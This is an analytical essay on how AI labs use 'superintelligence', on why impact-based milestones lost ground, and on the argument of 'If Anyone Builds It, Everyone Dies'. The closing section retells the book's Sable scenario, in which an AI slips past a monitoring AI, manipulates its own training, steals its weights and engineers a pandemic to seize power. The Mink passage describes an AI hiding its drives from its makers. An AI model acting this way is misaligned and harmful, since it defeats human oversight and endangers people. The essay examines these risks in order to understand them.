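On 30 June 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reorganised the company's AI research and product teams under the name Meta Superintelligence Labs and added a new lab to develop the next generation of models. "Developing superintelligence is coming into sight," he told staff in a memo obtained by Goldman (2025, *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*). As part of a $14.3 billion deal with the data-labelling company Scale AI, he hired its head, Alexandr Wang, to run the organisation.

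The memo named 11 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta had reportedly offered some people $100 million. A prominent source for that figure was Sam Altman, who claimed that Meta was offering signing bonuses of that size (Fortune, 2025). The figure should be treated with caution because Meta was trying to hire his staff. Meta, which had just adopted the word "superintelligence", also recruited Gross, a founder of SSI and by then its chief executive.

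Zuckerberg explained what he meant by "personal" a month later in a public letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, leaving humanity to "live on a dole of its output". A personal superintelligence would instead help each user pursue their own goals, probably through devices such as glasses that capture what the wearer sees and hears. "Personal" therefore describes who directs the system and doesn't limit how capable or autonomous it may be.

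He didn't define superintelligence. As evidence that it was near, he said Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves. He called the improvement slow but "undeniable" and gave no figures.

His second letter, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, came out on 10 August 2026 and is far longer. In it, Zuckerberg turns "personal" from a product idea into a theory of safety. He argues that people's values conflict, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, and that safety must come from a balance of power between many systems with different owners. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but that justice would be fairer than it is now if everyone had one.

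Zuckerberg also redefines alignment to fit the theory. The term usually covers the aims of developers as well as users, but he includes only users' aims. In his view, an agent should share a person's goals, within legal and safety limits, and shouldn't enforce the company's values. He complains that a rival's model refused to help write a letter to parents on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical.

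He then argues that billions of people will use such agents only if they trust them, so widespread use would show that alignment to individuals' interests had been solved. This inference is weak because people can trust a product based on how it has behaved so far, while worries about very capable systems are mostly about how they would behave in situations that haven't come up yet.

Recursive self-improvement is a harder problem for the theory, as Zuckerberg partly admits. He expects any laboratory that doesn't devote substantial computing power to it to fall behind. He also accepts that a self-improving system might get 100 times more intelligence out of each gigawatt, and so outweigh everyone else combined. He proposes that companies build enough computing capacity to reserve a large majority of it for people's own goals. But if self-improving systems had only 10% of the computing power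 and used it 100 times as efficiently, they would have about eleven times the effective capacity of everything that people directed. The plan works only if the efficiency gains reach people's own agents quickly, and he doesn't explain in the letter how to ensure that.

The letter's one concrete commitment about control is to give Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them.

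Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told reporters that Meta's path was "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment" and called for governments to pause advanced AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Chan and Ortutay (2026) pointed out in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Zuckerberg's letter came days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

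Unlike SSI, Meta has released models under its new organisation. In July 2026, *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covered Muse Spark 1.1 among the major releases, and in August Meta released Muse Glimmer, whose weights anyone can download. Meta doesn't seem to regard either model as the superintelligence the organisation was founded to build, since Zuckerberg still places superintelligence "in the next few years" in his August letter.

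### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI, announced his superintelligence team on 6 November 2025. Karén Simonyan, the unit's chief scientist, and other senior researchers shifted their attention to it, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025).

Of the three founding texts, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes the system itself in the most detail. Suleyman defines humanist superintelligence as advanced AI that always works in the service of people, and he expects it to take the form of systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific". He rules out an unlimited entity with a high degree of autonomy because no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met can explain how to guarantee the safety of a system designed to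 keep getting smarter. He argues that people would have to keep containing and aligning such a system forever, and that narrower systems pose less severe problems of this kind.

Suleyman's main example is medical diagnosis. Every issue of the New England Journal of Medicine includes a case challenge in which readers diagnose a patient from a list of symptoms. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a program that coordinates other AI models, scored 85% on these cases, while human doctors "max out at about 20%" and order many more tests. This is the closest any of the three organisations comes to a testable standard, but the essay is inconsistent about the human score, which it also puts in the low single digits even for experts. Diagnosing difficult written cases is also only part of a doctor's work.

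Suleyman's term "medical superintelligence" is far from the usual meaning of the word. He writes that superintelligence goes far beyond human performance at all tasks, then applies the word to a system that does one kind of task. Such a system doesn't meet Bostrom's definition, and neither did AlphaGo. Google DeepMind's scale would class it as narrow even if it outperformed every doctor. The AI companion Suleyman wants everyone to have presents the opposite problem, because helping people learn, work and carry the mental load of daily life is about as general as an application can be.

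A less flattering explanation for the narrow focus may be Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. Goldman and Kahn (2025) explain in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that the agreement clearly limited what Suleyman could do when he joined Microsoft in 2024. He was already talking about humanist superintelligence in July 2025, before the two companies renegotiated. The technology writer M.G. Siegler pointed out at the time, in *The Endless Rebranding of AI*, that the contract barred Microsoft from working on AGI, and he suspected that the company was presenting this restriction as a virtue.

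That suspicion was reasonable in July. But by November the new agreement had freed Microsoft to build its own frontier models, and Suleyman still kept the restriction in his plans. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". This is some evidence that he means it, although it is easier to keep a slogan than to turn down a more capable model.

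### Wang's warning of November 2026

On 21 November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, and many important theorems depend on it. The next day, Wang wrote on X that superintelligence was close and that humanity's actions over the next year would have great consequences.

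Raj (2026) quotes Wang's argument at length in *Superintelligence is arriving*. It begins in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model started to solve the hardest problems in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. Wang reasoned that those problems demand more intellectual ability than most people's daily work, so a lack of intelligence couldn't be what kept AI from doing that work. He thought the obstacles were a lack of context, specialist knowledge and practical execution, and that developers had removed many of them over the next two years.

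He then applied the same reasoning to research. He considers the Riemann Hypothesis perhaps the most intellectually demanding problem humanity has devised, and AI research much less so. If AI can help prove the hypothesis, he argues, it must be intelligent enough to automate AI research and become "clearly superhuman" at improving itself. The remaining gaps in every field would be "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

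The argument rests on a claimed proof that mathematicians are still checking, according to Raj, although ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) treats the problem as solved. A person found the claimed proof using an AI system, so it also matters how much of the work was Claude's.

Even a correct proof would leave a gap in the argument. A mathematician can often test an idea by reasoning alone, but an AI researcher may have to train a large model to test one, and a biologist may have to wait for cells to grow. Wang puts these delays under "plumbing" and "experimentation", as though they were minor, but they could take up most of the time. His own account suggests as much, since he says it took two years to get from hard school mathematics to useful general assistants. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so a system that lacked know-how in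 most fields wouldn't yet qualify, however well it reasoned.

None of this makes the prediction unreasonable. Two years isn't long, and AI research is mostly done on computers, so its experiments are among the easiest to automate.

Wang's conclusion was unusual for the head of an organisation named after superintelligence. He doubted that people could keep control of systems that improve themselves without restriction, or of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than humans in every field. He accused the industry of "lazy thinking" for assuming that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is making it safe. He opposed handing society over to AI.

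In a follow-up post, which ETV Bharat reproduces, Wang admitted that leaders of other laboratories had said much of this before. His own contribution was the claim that "this path is not inevitable". As evidence that leadership matters, he cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months, its leading role in an agreement he called the "SI Accords", which its competitors also signed, and Zuckerberg's call for laboratories to spend most of their computing power on serving people instead of on recursive self-improvement.

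The delay is hard to reconcile with Meta's August letter, in which Zuckerberg warned that any policy slowing American releases "even by a month" could put the country's lead at risk. A company can consistently choose to wait while opposing a requirement to do so, but if a month matters that much, a voluntary delay of several months should worry Zuckerberg too. If the delay did Meta little harm, the case against a compulsory one looks weaker. Wang thinks a good outcome probably needs the whole industry to change course, which is difficult to arrange through voluntary choices alone.

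### Brand names and design choices

Many observers have seen the adjectives "personal" and "humanist" mainly as marketing. Siegler described in July 2025 how the industry had moved from "AI" to "AGI" and then to "superintelligence" as each term became muddled or, in the case of AGI, tied up in contracts. The two adjectives had then appeared within days of each other. He noted that the press often used AGI and superintelligence interchangeably, and concluded that without concrete definitions "it's all just marketing anyway". Fortune (2025) found Zuckerberg's pitch for personal superintelligence underwhelming. A year later, 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* described a future that would be good primarily for Meta.

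The companies' own usage supports the complaint. Microsoft refers to "medical superintelligence", and Zuckerberg writes of "a cybersecurity superintelligence" and a "superintelligent learning assistant". His example of personal superintelligence is an agent that plans recipes for him and his daughter to bake. If being very good at one thing is enough, then Deep Blue was a chess superintelligence in 1997. Elon Musk went further and wrote as if superintelligence had already arrived. After the announcement about the Riemann Hypothesis, he described the proof as "achieved by super intelligence" in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces.

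Broader use of the word "superintelligence" is a practical problem for people who think that building it could kill everyone. If the word comes to cover a good diagnostic tool, their warning sounds absurd. Some of them have therefore proposed a separate term, "overwhelming superintelligence", for AI that is vastly smarter than humanity as a whole and could outmanoeuvre it strategically. They argue that most of the systems people will want to discuss in the coming years will be somewhat general and somewhat superintelligent, and that trying to stop people from calling them "superintelligence" is futile. The new term is clumsy enough that marketing departments won't want it. "Transformative AI" would be too broad, because it covers many more systems than the ones these people fear most.

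The proposal met several objections. One was that "superintelligence" already had a good definition, which no existing system met, so abandoning it would only reward hype. A more substantial objection was that whether an AI can overwhelm humanity depends on humanity's defences as well as on the AI's intelligence. A system only moderately smarter than people might take over a badly defended world, so "takeover-capable AI" would describe the danger more directly. Others wanted to distinguish uncontrollable AI from AI that could build something uncontrollable, since people might still manage the second kind by limiting its resources. It was also unclear whether to count systems individually or as a group, because thousands of moderate systems that coordinate well might together be overwhelming even if no single one was, a possibility that recalls Bostrom's collective superintelligence.

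The term "overwhelming superintelligence" is useful for the narrow purpose its supporters had in mind, but the objection about defences is right. What a system could do against a given set of safeguards matters more for choosing precautions than how far its intelligence exceeds ours.

The companies can fairly reply that their adjectives describe real choices, since each adjective commits its company to a different constraint. SSI would break its promise if it sold ordinary products or let capability advance faster than safety, although outsiders would see only the sales. Meta would break its promise if it kept its strongest models for itself, which Zuckerberg calls the most dangerous course a leading laboratory could take. Microsoft would break its promise if it built a general system with a high degree of autonomy.

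The adjectives also suit the companies that chose them. Billions of individuals already use Meta's products, and SSI had no products to give up. Self-interest doesn't discredit these design choices, but the companies have given up little for them so far. Microsoft's restriction is the most likely to put the company at a disadvantage, because it limits what the system can do. Suleyman concedes that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster, and he thinks companies and governments will have to coordinate to overcome this.

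## Why milestones defined by impact lost ground

The evidence supports only part of the common account that impact-defined milestones such as "transformative AI" lost ground to capability-defined ones in these years. People almost certainly use "superintelligence" more than they did in 2022. Safe Superintelligence, Meta and Microsoft all named their projects for what a future system would be able to do, and none of them promised a particular effect on growth or jobs. But there is hardly any evidence that people use "transformative AI" less, and the clearest case of anyone giving up an impact-defined milestone is a clause in a commercial contract.

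### What the counts show

In *Superintelligence*, Nerlich (2024) checked how often the word appears in four sources. The Oxford English Dictionary's frequency chart, which ends in 2010, shows it as rare but slowly rising from 1920. In Google's Ngram Viewer, which counts words in scanned books, it remains rare until about 2014, the year of Bostrom's book, and then climbs sharply. Coverage in the news database Nexis rises slightly around 2014 and almost vertically from around 2022, probably because of ChatGPT. Google Trends, which tracks searches, shows the biggest spike in 2020, when a film called *Superintelligence* came out.

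Nerlich describes these curves without giving figures, and she wrote in October 2024, before Altman declared superintelligence OpenAI's aim and Meta and Microsoft adopted the word. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2025 and 2026. Exploding Topics, which sells search-trend data, estimates in *Ai superintelligence* that searches for that phrase grew by 3,233%, but only to about 2,900, which implies a starting point below 100.

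Any count of a phrase's use in those years would also need a baseline. Estrada (2025) reported in *Earnings calls citing ‘AI’ surge in 2025 as ‘uncertainty’ mentions fade* that "AI" was the most-used term on S&P 500 earnings calls that year. Almost any phrase containing "AI" probably became more common too, so a rise in "AI superintelligence" may only mean that people were talking about AI more.

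Counting uses of "transformative" is harder still, because language models overuse the word. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) found that the share of academic articles containing it rose from 0.7% to 5.6% within a few years. Most of those articles are presumably not about change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) contradicts the common account, claiming that technical authors now prefer terms such as "frontier AI", "general purpose AI" and "transformative AI" to the older speculative vocabulary. But it gives no counts to support this, and the word it describes as having largely disappeared is "ultraintelligence", Good's term from the 1960s. It also praises the newer terms for emphasising "measurable capabilities", which is nearly the opposite of what Karnofsky meant by "transformative".

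Parliamentary records are small but easier to interpret. The UK House of Lords considered three items on superintelligence within nine days in early 2026. On 26 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked how the government planned to regulate "superintelligent AI". The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that people still disagreed about what superintelligence was and whether anyone could achieve it. She then discussed the opportunities and risks of "advanced transformative AI", according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the official record.

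In a debate three days later, a peer thanked ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, for its support (transcript on Parallel Parliament). On 3 February Baroness Berger asked the government when it thought superintelligence would arrive. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (also on Parallel Parliament). Three items are too few to show a trend, and a campaign group seems to have been involved in at least one of them. But the minister answered a question about superintelligence by talking about transformative AI, so the government, at least, was still using the impact term.

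Only a rough estimate exists for the US Congress. *What Washington Says About AGI* used language models to find and score politicians' public statements, and concluded that roughly 20 of the 535 members were "AGI-pilled", meaning that they took the prospect of AGI seriously. This estimate measures attitudes and tells us little about which terms members prefer. In a hearing described in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Representative Jill Tokuda called artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats and then asked about "an independent AGI or ASI actor", so she, at least, saw no need to choose between the terms.

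Terms defined by impact have also lasted where effects are the subject. Economists study growth and wages in a field they call the economics of transformative AI. Anton Korinek, an early academic user of "transformative AI", works in that field. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated AI research is an example among developers. "Transformative AI" probably lost its share of a much larger public conversation, in which few people had ever used the term.

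### A definition that most people misread

One of several explanations for that loss goes back to Open Philanthropy, which promoted the term. In a 2019 note for the organisation, Muehlhauser admitted that "most people who encounter this definition (understandably) misunderstand what we mean by it". He attributed this partly to the popularity of the phrase "fourth industrial revolution", which sounds like Karnofsky's definition but is usually used for a far smaller change.

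Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. On these measures, the transition after the first industrial revolution is much larger than those associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the second and third industrial revolutions, which a "fourth" would follow. Someone who takes "transformative AI" to mean a better-run factory is therefore thinking of a different kind of event.

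The misreading is well documented, since Muehlhauser was reporting his own organisation's experience and had no reason to exaggerate it. But his note came out a year before Cotra's forecasting report, which made "TAI" a standard abbreviation among specialists. The misreading therefore helps explain why the term never spread far beyond those specialists, but it can't explain why anything changed after 2023. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, keeps the note online with a warning that some of its content may be outdated.

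### Four definitions and no clear threshold

Specialists who read the definition correctly could still disagree about what met it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compared four definitions of transformative AI and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Dafoe set no standard for what counted as a "radical" change, and Horowitz's range was very wide, stopping only at superintelligence. Karnofsky's definition, and a later one by Baobao Zhang and Dafoe, used the industrial revolution as the standard, but it was unclear how anyone would judge whether a change was comparable.

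Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed replacing the single threshold with three levels. All three involve "practically irreversible" change, which no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources available to it. Electricity is an example, because getting rid of it now would probably kill a great many people.

- Narrowly transformative AI could cause such change mainly in one domain, as nuclear weapons did in war.
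- Transformative AI could cause it across most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. One sign would be a widespread rise in productivity.
- Radically transformative AI could do all that and also radically change the measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

This scale is clearer than what came before, but it gave an existing term a new meaning. What Karnofsky called transformative AI is *radically* transformative AI on this scale, while "transformative AI" alone now refers to AI with an impact comparable to that of electricity. The term already had several senses, so anyone who adopted the scale would have had to explain which one they meant.

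Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also defined each level by its potential impact, because nobody can be sure in advance what a given type of system will do to society. This lets people apply the label before any impact occurs. It also moves the definition some way towards capability, because a claim about what a system *could* do to the economy is a judgment about the system, which growth figures can't settle.

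The vagueness of these milestones is well documented, but the inference that it reduced their use is not very strong, because "superintelligence" is also vague and has stayed in use. Bostrom's definition relies on the phrase "greatly exceeds," and Altman's essays of 2024 and 2025 use the term without defining it.

### Capability arrives before the statistics move

A more serious problem for impact milestones is that they come late. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer finishes a system that can do all remote work, and the impact milestone is economic growth of 10% a year. Firms without the system grow at 2% a year, and firms with it grow at 20%. Each year, another 10% of all firms adopt it. If all firms are the same size, growth in a given year is 2% plus 18 percentage points multiplied by the share of firms that have adopted the system.

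| Year after the system exists | Firms using it | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 20% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 30% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 40% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 50% | 11.0% |

The economy passes the milestone in the fifth year. (This calculation ignores that firms with the system come to make up more of the economy, which would bring the date forward by about a year.) If only a twentieth of firms adopted the same system each year, the economy would pass the milestone in the ninth year. So the date of an impact milestone depends on how quickly firms adopt a system as well as on what developers build.

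ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts an AI system into unfamiliar game-like environments without written instructions, so it must work out the goal for itself. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on it with the testers' standard software, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). With an adapter that preserved OpenAI's reasoning state between requests, it scored 99.9%, which leaves the benchmark almost no room to measure further progress.

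The economic evidence lagged well behind. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), published five weeks before Astra's release, analyzed 490,000 earnings-call transcripts. It concluded that AI had changed how executives talk about productivity, but that its effects were not yet clearly visible in aggregate productivity data. About 95% of the sentences on productivity that mentioned AI were about future gains. This figure reflects executives' expectations and is only an indirect guide to how many firms have adopted AI or what they use it for.

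The gap between test scores and productivity may be the ordinary delay before a new technology pays off. Or the tests may overstate how useful the systems are, in which case the missing productivity is informative and impact milestones are working as intended. Capability isn't simple to measure either, since the same model scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the software around it. Writers who see AI as a normal technology expect slow adoption to set the pace of change whatever the scores are. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, however, thought AI might spread much faster than electricity did, because it fits into information technology that firms already have.

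There is good evidence of a lag. The claim that it led people to change their vocabulary is an inference, but a natural one for anyone worried about loss of control, since 3.8% growth in year 1 could easily be mistaken for an ordinary good year.

### The $100 billion clause

OpenAI and Microsoft tried to make a milestone of this general kind legally binding but gave up. OpenAI's mission statement defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that an agreement that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs a more concrete definition.

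Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information on an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under the agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. According to documents OpenAI gave investors, that sum was about $100 billion.

The reported wording covers systems *able* to generate $100 billion in profit, though people usually shorten it to "AGI means $100 billion in profit". OpenAI might not have had to earn the money first, but somebody would have had to estimate future profits, which depend on prices, rivals and the cost of computing as much as on how good the model is. A fairly ordinary assistant with two billion subscribers might have qualified, while a far more capable system might not have if three competitors were selling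 something similar at cost. This makes it a very poor definition of intelligence, but it makes sense as a way to ensure that early investors got paid before the terms changed.

It also mattered who decided, because OpenAI alone could determine when it had reached AGI, and doing so could have ended or changed Microsoft's rights. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely, and Fortune (2025) describes the resulting tension. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify AGI. Microsoft secured access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any models that reached AGI. But OpenAI said at the time that it would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, so a large amount of money still depended on the panel's decision.

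The arrangement lasted six months. Under an amended agreement of 27 April 2026, the revenue payments continue through 2030, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement by OpenAI (2026) doesn't mention AGI, and The Decoder reported that the clause was gone. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reported that no panel remains to declare AGI and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce it, and concluded that the concept now mattered almost only as a narrative.

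This explanation is the best documented, although the profit threshold itself is known only through press reports. But it only weakly supports the idea that capability milestones replaced impact milestones. The companies first replaced a profit test with experts' judgment, then replaced the experts with a date and a cap. With that much money involved, they didn't want to depend on either kind of milestone.

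### "AGI" wore out too

Altman was one of several executives to tire of "AGI" in 2025. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) described a change of mood across Silicon Valley that summer, and Gizmodo collected examples. Dario Amodei had "always disliked" the term, and his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, called it "outdated". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, didn't expect anyone to meet his company's contractual definition of AGI any time soon, and he dismissed self-declared AGI as "benchmark hacking".

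Digitpatrox's *Even the AI companies are tired of talking about AGI* compared the term to teenage slang that falls out of use once grandparents start asking what it means. Some in the industry said they had moved on to loftier goals. Gizmodo doubted this and suspected a simpler explanation involving the large language models that most of these companies depend on. If Gizmodo suspected that these models had stalled, Astra's scores make that view hard to maintain.

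Whatever people's motives for dropping the word, there was a good reason to do so, because people meant different things by it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, described three people who believe they are discussing the same thing. One means OpenAI's o3 with access to tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means AI that works exactly like a human brain, including consciousness. She called a word that allows this confusion "actively anti-helpful".

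These complaints are about AGI, which most people define by capability, so they don't show that terms defined by impact lost ground. If anything, the complaints should have helped "transformative AI", but the executives who wanted a replacement for "AGI" mostly chose "superintelligence" or "powerful AI".

The retreat from the term "AGI" didn't last, either. In September 2026, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI president Greg Brockman said of AGI, "for me personally, I do think we're there". According to the AGI Society, neither man gave a definition or a test. A year earlier, a remark like Brockman's would have raised an awkward question about Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. By September 2026, no payment depended on whether AGI had been reached, which may have made the word easier to use.

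By then "human level" was also becoming less useful as a milestone. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on ARC-AGI-3, and the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came in November. If a system can do this but still can't run a small office, no particular day marks its arrival at human level, because it is above people in some fields and below them in others. "Superintelligence" at least refers to a point beyond this mix of strengths and weaknesses.

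This may explain why people kept using "superintelligence" in 2026, though that is an inference. It probably wasn't the original cause, because Altman had announced the move beyond AGI in January 2025, well before these results. It also isn't an argument against impact terms, since Karnofsky had chosen his with uneven abilities in mind.

### A further goal, and critics who used the same word

The explanation that best fits the timing is that developers named superintelligence as a further goal and their opponents objected to it by name. OpenAI announced this aim in January 2025, and Meta and Microsoft named teams for superintelligence later that year. Many critics had been using the word since Bostrom's book, but now they could use it to oppose the companies' stated goal, without first having to persuade anyone that somebody was trying to build superintelligence.

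Senator Sanders announced his proposal for a permanent ban on superintelligence on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra. He was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and he appealed to what AI company leaders had themselves acknowledged about losing control of their technology. That argument works best in the companies' own vocabulary. If he had called for a ban on "transformative AI", he would have had to explain the term first and might have seemed opposed to benefits such as curing diseases.

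Milestones defined by impact are also impractical as the basis for a ban. A legislature can forbid building a system with certain abilities, but a ban on causing a transition comparable to the industrial revolution would be pointless by the time a court could establish that one had happened. Anyone who wants to stop a technology in advance needs a term for the technology itself rather than for its effects.

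The order of events is documented, but it is an inference that the companies' choice of word caused the critics' choice, and campaign groups such as ControlAI clearly had their own reasons for choosing it. Company language has also kept changing. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that by August 2026 leading developers were talking about "the singularity", meaning the point at which machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Demis Hassabis said humanity was "in the foothills" of it. A singularity in that sense is a process with observable effects on the speed of research, so some executives had indirectly returned to describing impact.

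### What impact terms still do better

Impact milestones have a large advantage because people who disagree about a system can check them against something outside it. Nobody can refute Brockman's personal feeling that AGI is here, but if he had predicted that AI would raise annual growth above 10% by 2030, people could check whether he was right. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* makes the related point that testing for AGI may not be the best way to measure AI's abilities or its effects on the world.

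This advantage is limited, because growth can be measured but its causes can be disputed. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that scholars still disagree about how much the steam engine contributed to the industrial revolution, and that no single technology has clearly caused a change on that scale by itself. If growth reached 10%, economists could disagree for years about how much of it AI caused.

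Impact terms also don't assume a single scale of intelligence on which machines overtake people. Surveillance systems could entrench an authoritarian government without being generally intelligent, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that the AI of their time could already cause this kind of narrow but irreversible harm if states used it widely enough. Someone who waits for superintelligence might overlook such harm.

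Bostrom's definition is less vulnerable to this objection than it seems. A system that far outperforms people in virtually every domain is ahead however the domains are weighted, so the definition doesn't need a single scale. Statements about degree, such as Wang's superintelligence "1,000 times more capable" than humans or OpenAI's proposed limit on capability relative to people, do need a common unit. Perplexity is the only one OpenAI has named so far.

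Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also wanted to keep the vocabulary of impact because sceptics can use it. Many researchers then thought that radically transformative AI was centuries away or impossible, but they could still discuss AI having an effect as large as electricity's without conceding that machines would outthink everyone. This matters less for companies that have already declared superintelligence as their aim. But a government that has to plan for a future with or without superintelligence could still use impact terms to avoid prejudging which will happen, as Baroness Lloyd may have been doing.

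Thresholds based on how much AI accelerates research, such as Anthropic's, avoid some of the delay in growth figures, but the developer would do the measuring. National statisticians publish growth figures independently of AI companies, whereas outsiders currently learn how much AI speeds up work inside a laboratory mainly from the laboratory itself.

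## The argument of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and its critics

The best-known recent case against building superintelligence is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published on 16 September 2025. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), of which Soares is now president. Yudkowsky first aimed to build a superintelligence but soon came to worry more about the risks, as Collier recounts in *More Was Possible*, her review of the book. MIRI's pessimism was already well known. In April 2022 a co-founder announced, nominally as an April Fool's joke, that its new strategy was "death with dignity", according to Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

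The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is meant almost literally. The book's thesis, reproduced on the forum page *IABIED* (2025), is that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like today's understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. The book leaves open that people might one day learn to build one safely, but argues that nobody is close. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander guessed that MIRI puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at around 95–99%.

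### The premises

The argument has four main premises, and only the last two depend on very capable systems.

1. Developers grow modern AI systems through training and don't design them part by part, so they can't write values in by hand. This is true of today's chatbots.
2. Training a system to produce an outcome doesn't fix what the system comes to want. This would also apply to weaker systems, to the extent that they want anything.
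3. A superintelligence with alien aims would have both a reason to displace people and the means to do it. A weaker system might have the reason, but it would lack the means.
4. Nobody could undo the first failure, because nobody would be left to try again. This applies only to systems capable of defeating humanity.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supports its second premise with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, but it did so by giving them drives such as hunger, lust and the desire for status. People now use contraception, join celibate orders and eat calorie-free sweeteners, which someone who knew only what evolution selected for could hardly have predicted. Similarly, a company that trains an AI to follow commands might get a system that wants something only loosely connected to following commands.

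Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the point with Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to keep users engaged. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat with delight all day. With one "minor complication", it prefers artificial chat partners and kills the real ones. With another, it finds strings of nonsense that set off its sense of engagement more strongly than any conversation does, much as opioids affect people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a real system to have many such complications. They also expect Mink to hide them while its makers can still retrain it, perhaps without realising that it is being dishonest.

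The third premise doesn't require malice. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence's lack of interest in human flourishing to people's lack of interest in building houses with a prime number of stones. People would be in its way, or made of material it could use. They also reply to several reasons for hope, including that people might be useful to an AI as trading partners or pets. The premise is strongest for a system that pursues its aims without limit, because one with modest aims, or even slight regard for people, might leave them room to live.

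An impact-defined milestone is therefore no use to Yudkowsky and Soares. If they are right, the first effect large enough to count could kill everyone. They don't offer a capability milestone as a safe stopping point either. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that nobody knows where the critical thresholds are, so preventing superintelligence essentially means stopping all AI research and development.

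### The Sable scenario

The middle part of the book is a story about how the disaster might happen, which the authors present as only one possibility. A company called DeepAI builds Sable, an AI that becomes much cleverer when it runs on more chips at once. DeepAI tests it on hard mathematics problems using all its chips and takes some sensible precautions, such as forbidding Sable to improve itself, having a smaller AI watch Sable's thoughts, and planning to release only a much weaker version.

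Sable starts to think in an idiom that the smaller AI doesn't catch, and decides in that idiom to escape. It manipulates its training so that the consumer version inherits its new aims. Copies of that version find each other, steal Sable's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and run them on computers rented with stolen cryptocurrency. They also recruit people, including some who think Sable is their boyfriend.

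At this point Sable still needs people to keep the data centres running. It also avoids making itself fully superintelligent, because it doesn't know how to align its successor. So it releases a virus that feels like a light cold but a month later causes, on average, twelve different cancers. Desperate for cures, governments and companies give Sable enormous computing power and put AI to work across the economy. Sable eventually solves its alignment problem, becomes superintelligent and no longer needs anyone. It then kills people either directly or as a side effect, for instance when waste heat from its factories boils the oceans.

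The story is meant to show that a system could get from a laboratory to control of the world by fairly ordinary means, such as hacking, money and persuasion, despite some precautions. Sable does most of this before it is superintelligent, so the danger begins when a system can outmanoeuvre the people around it, which may be well before it meets Bostrom's definition.

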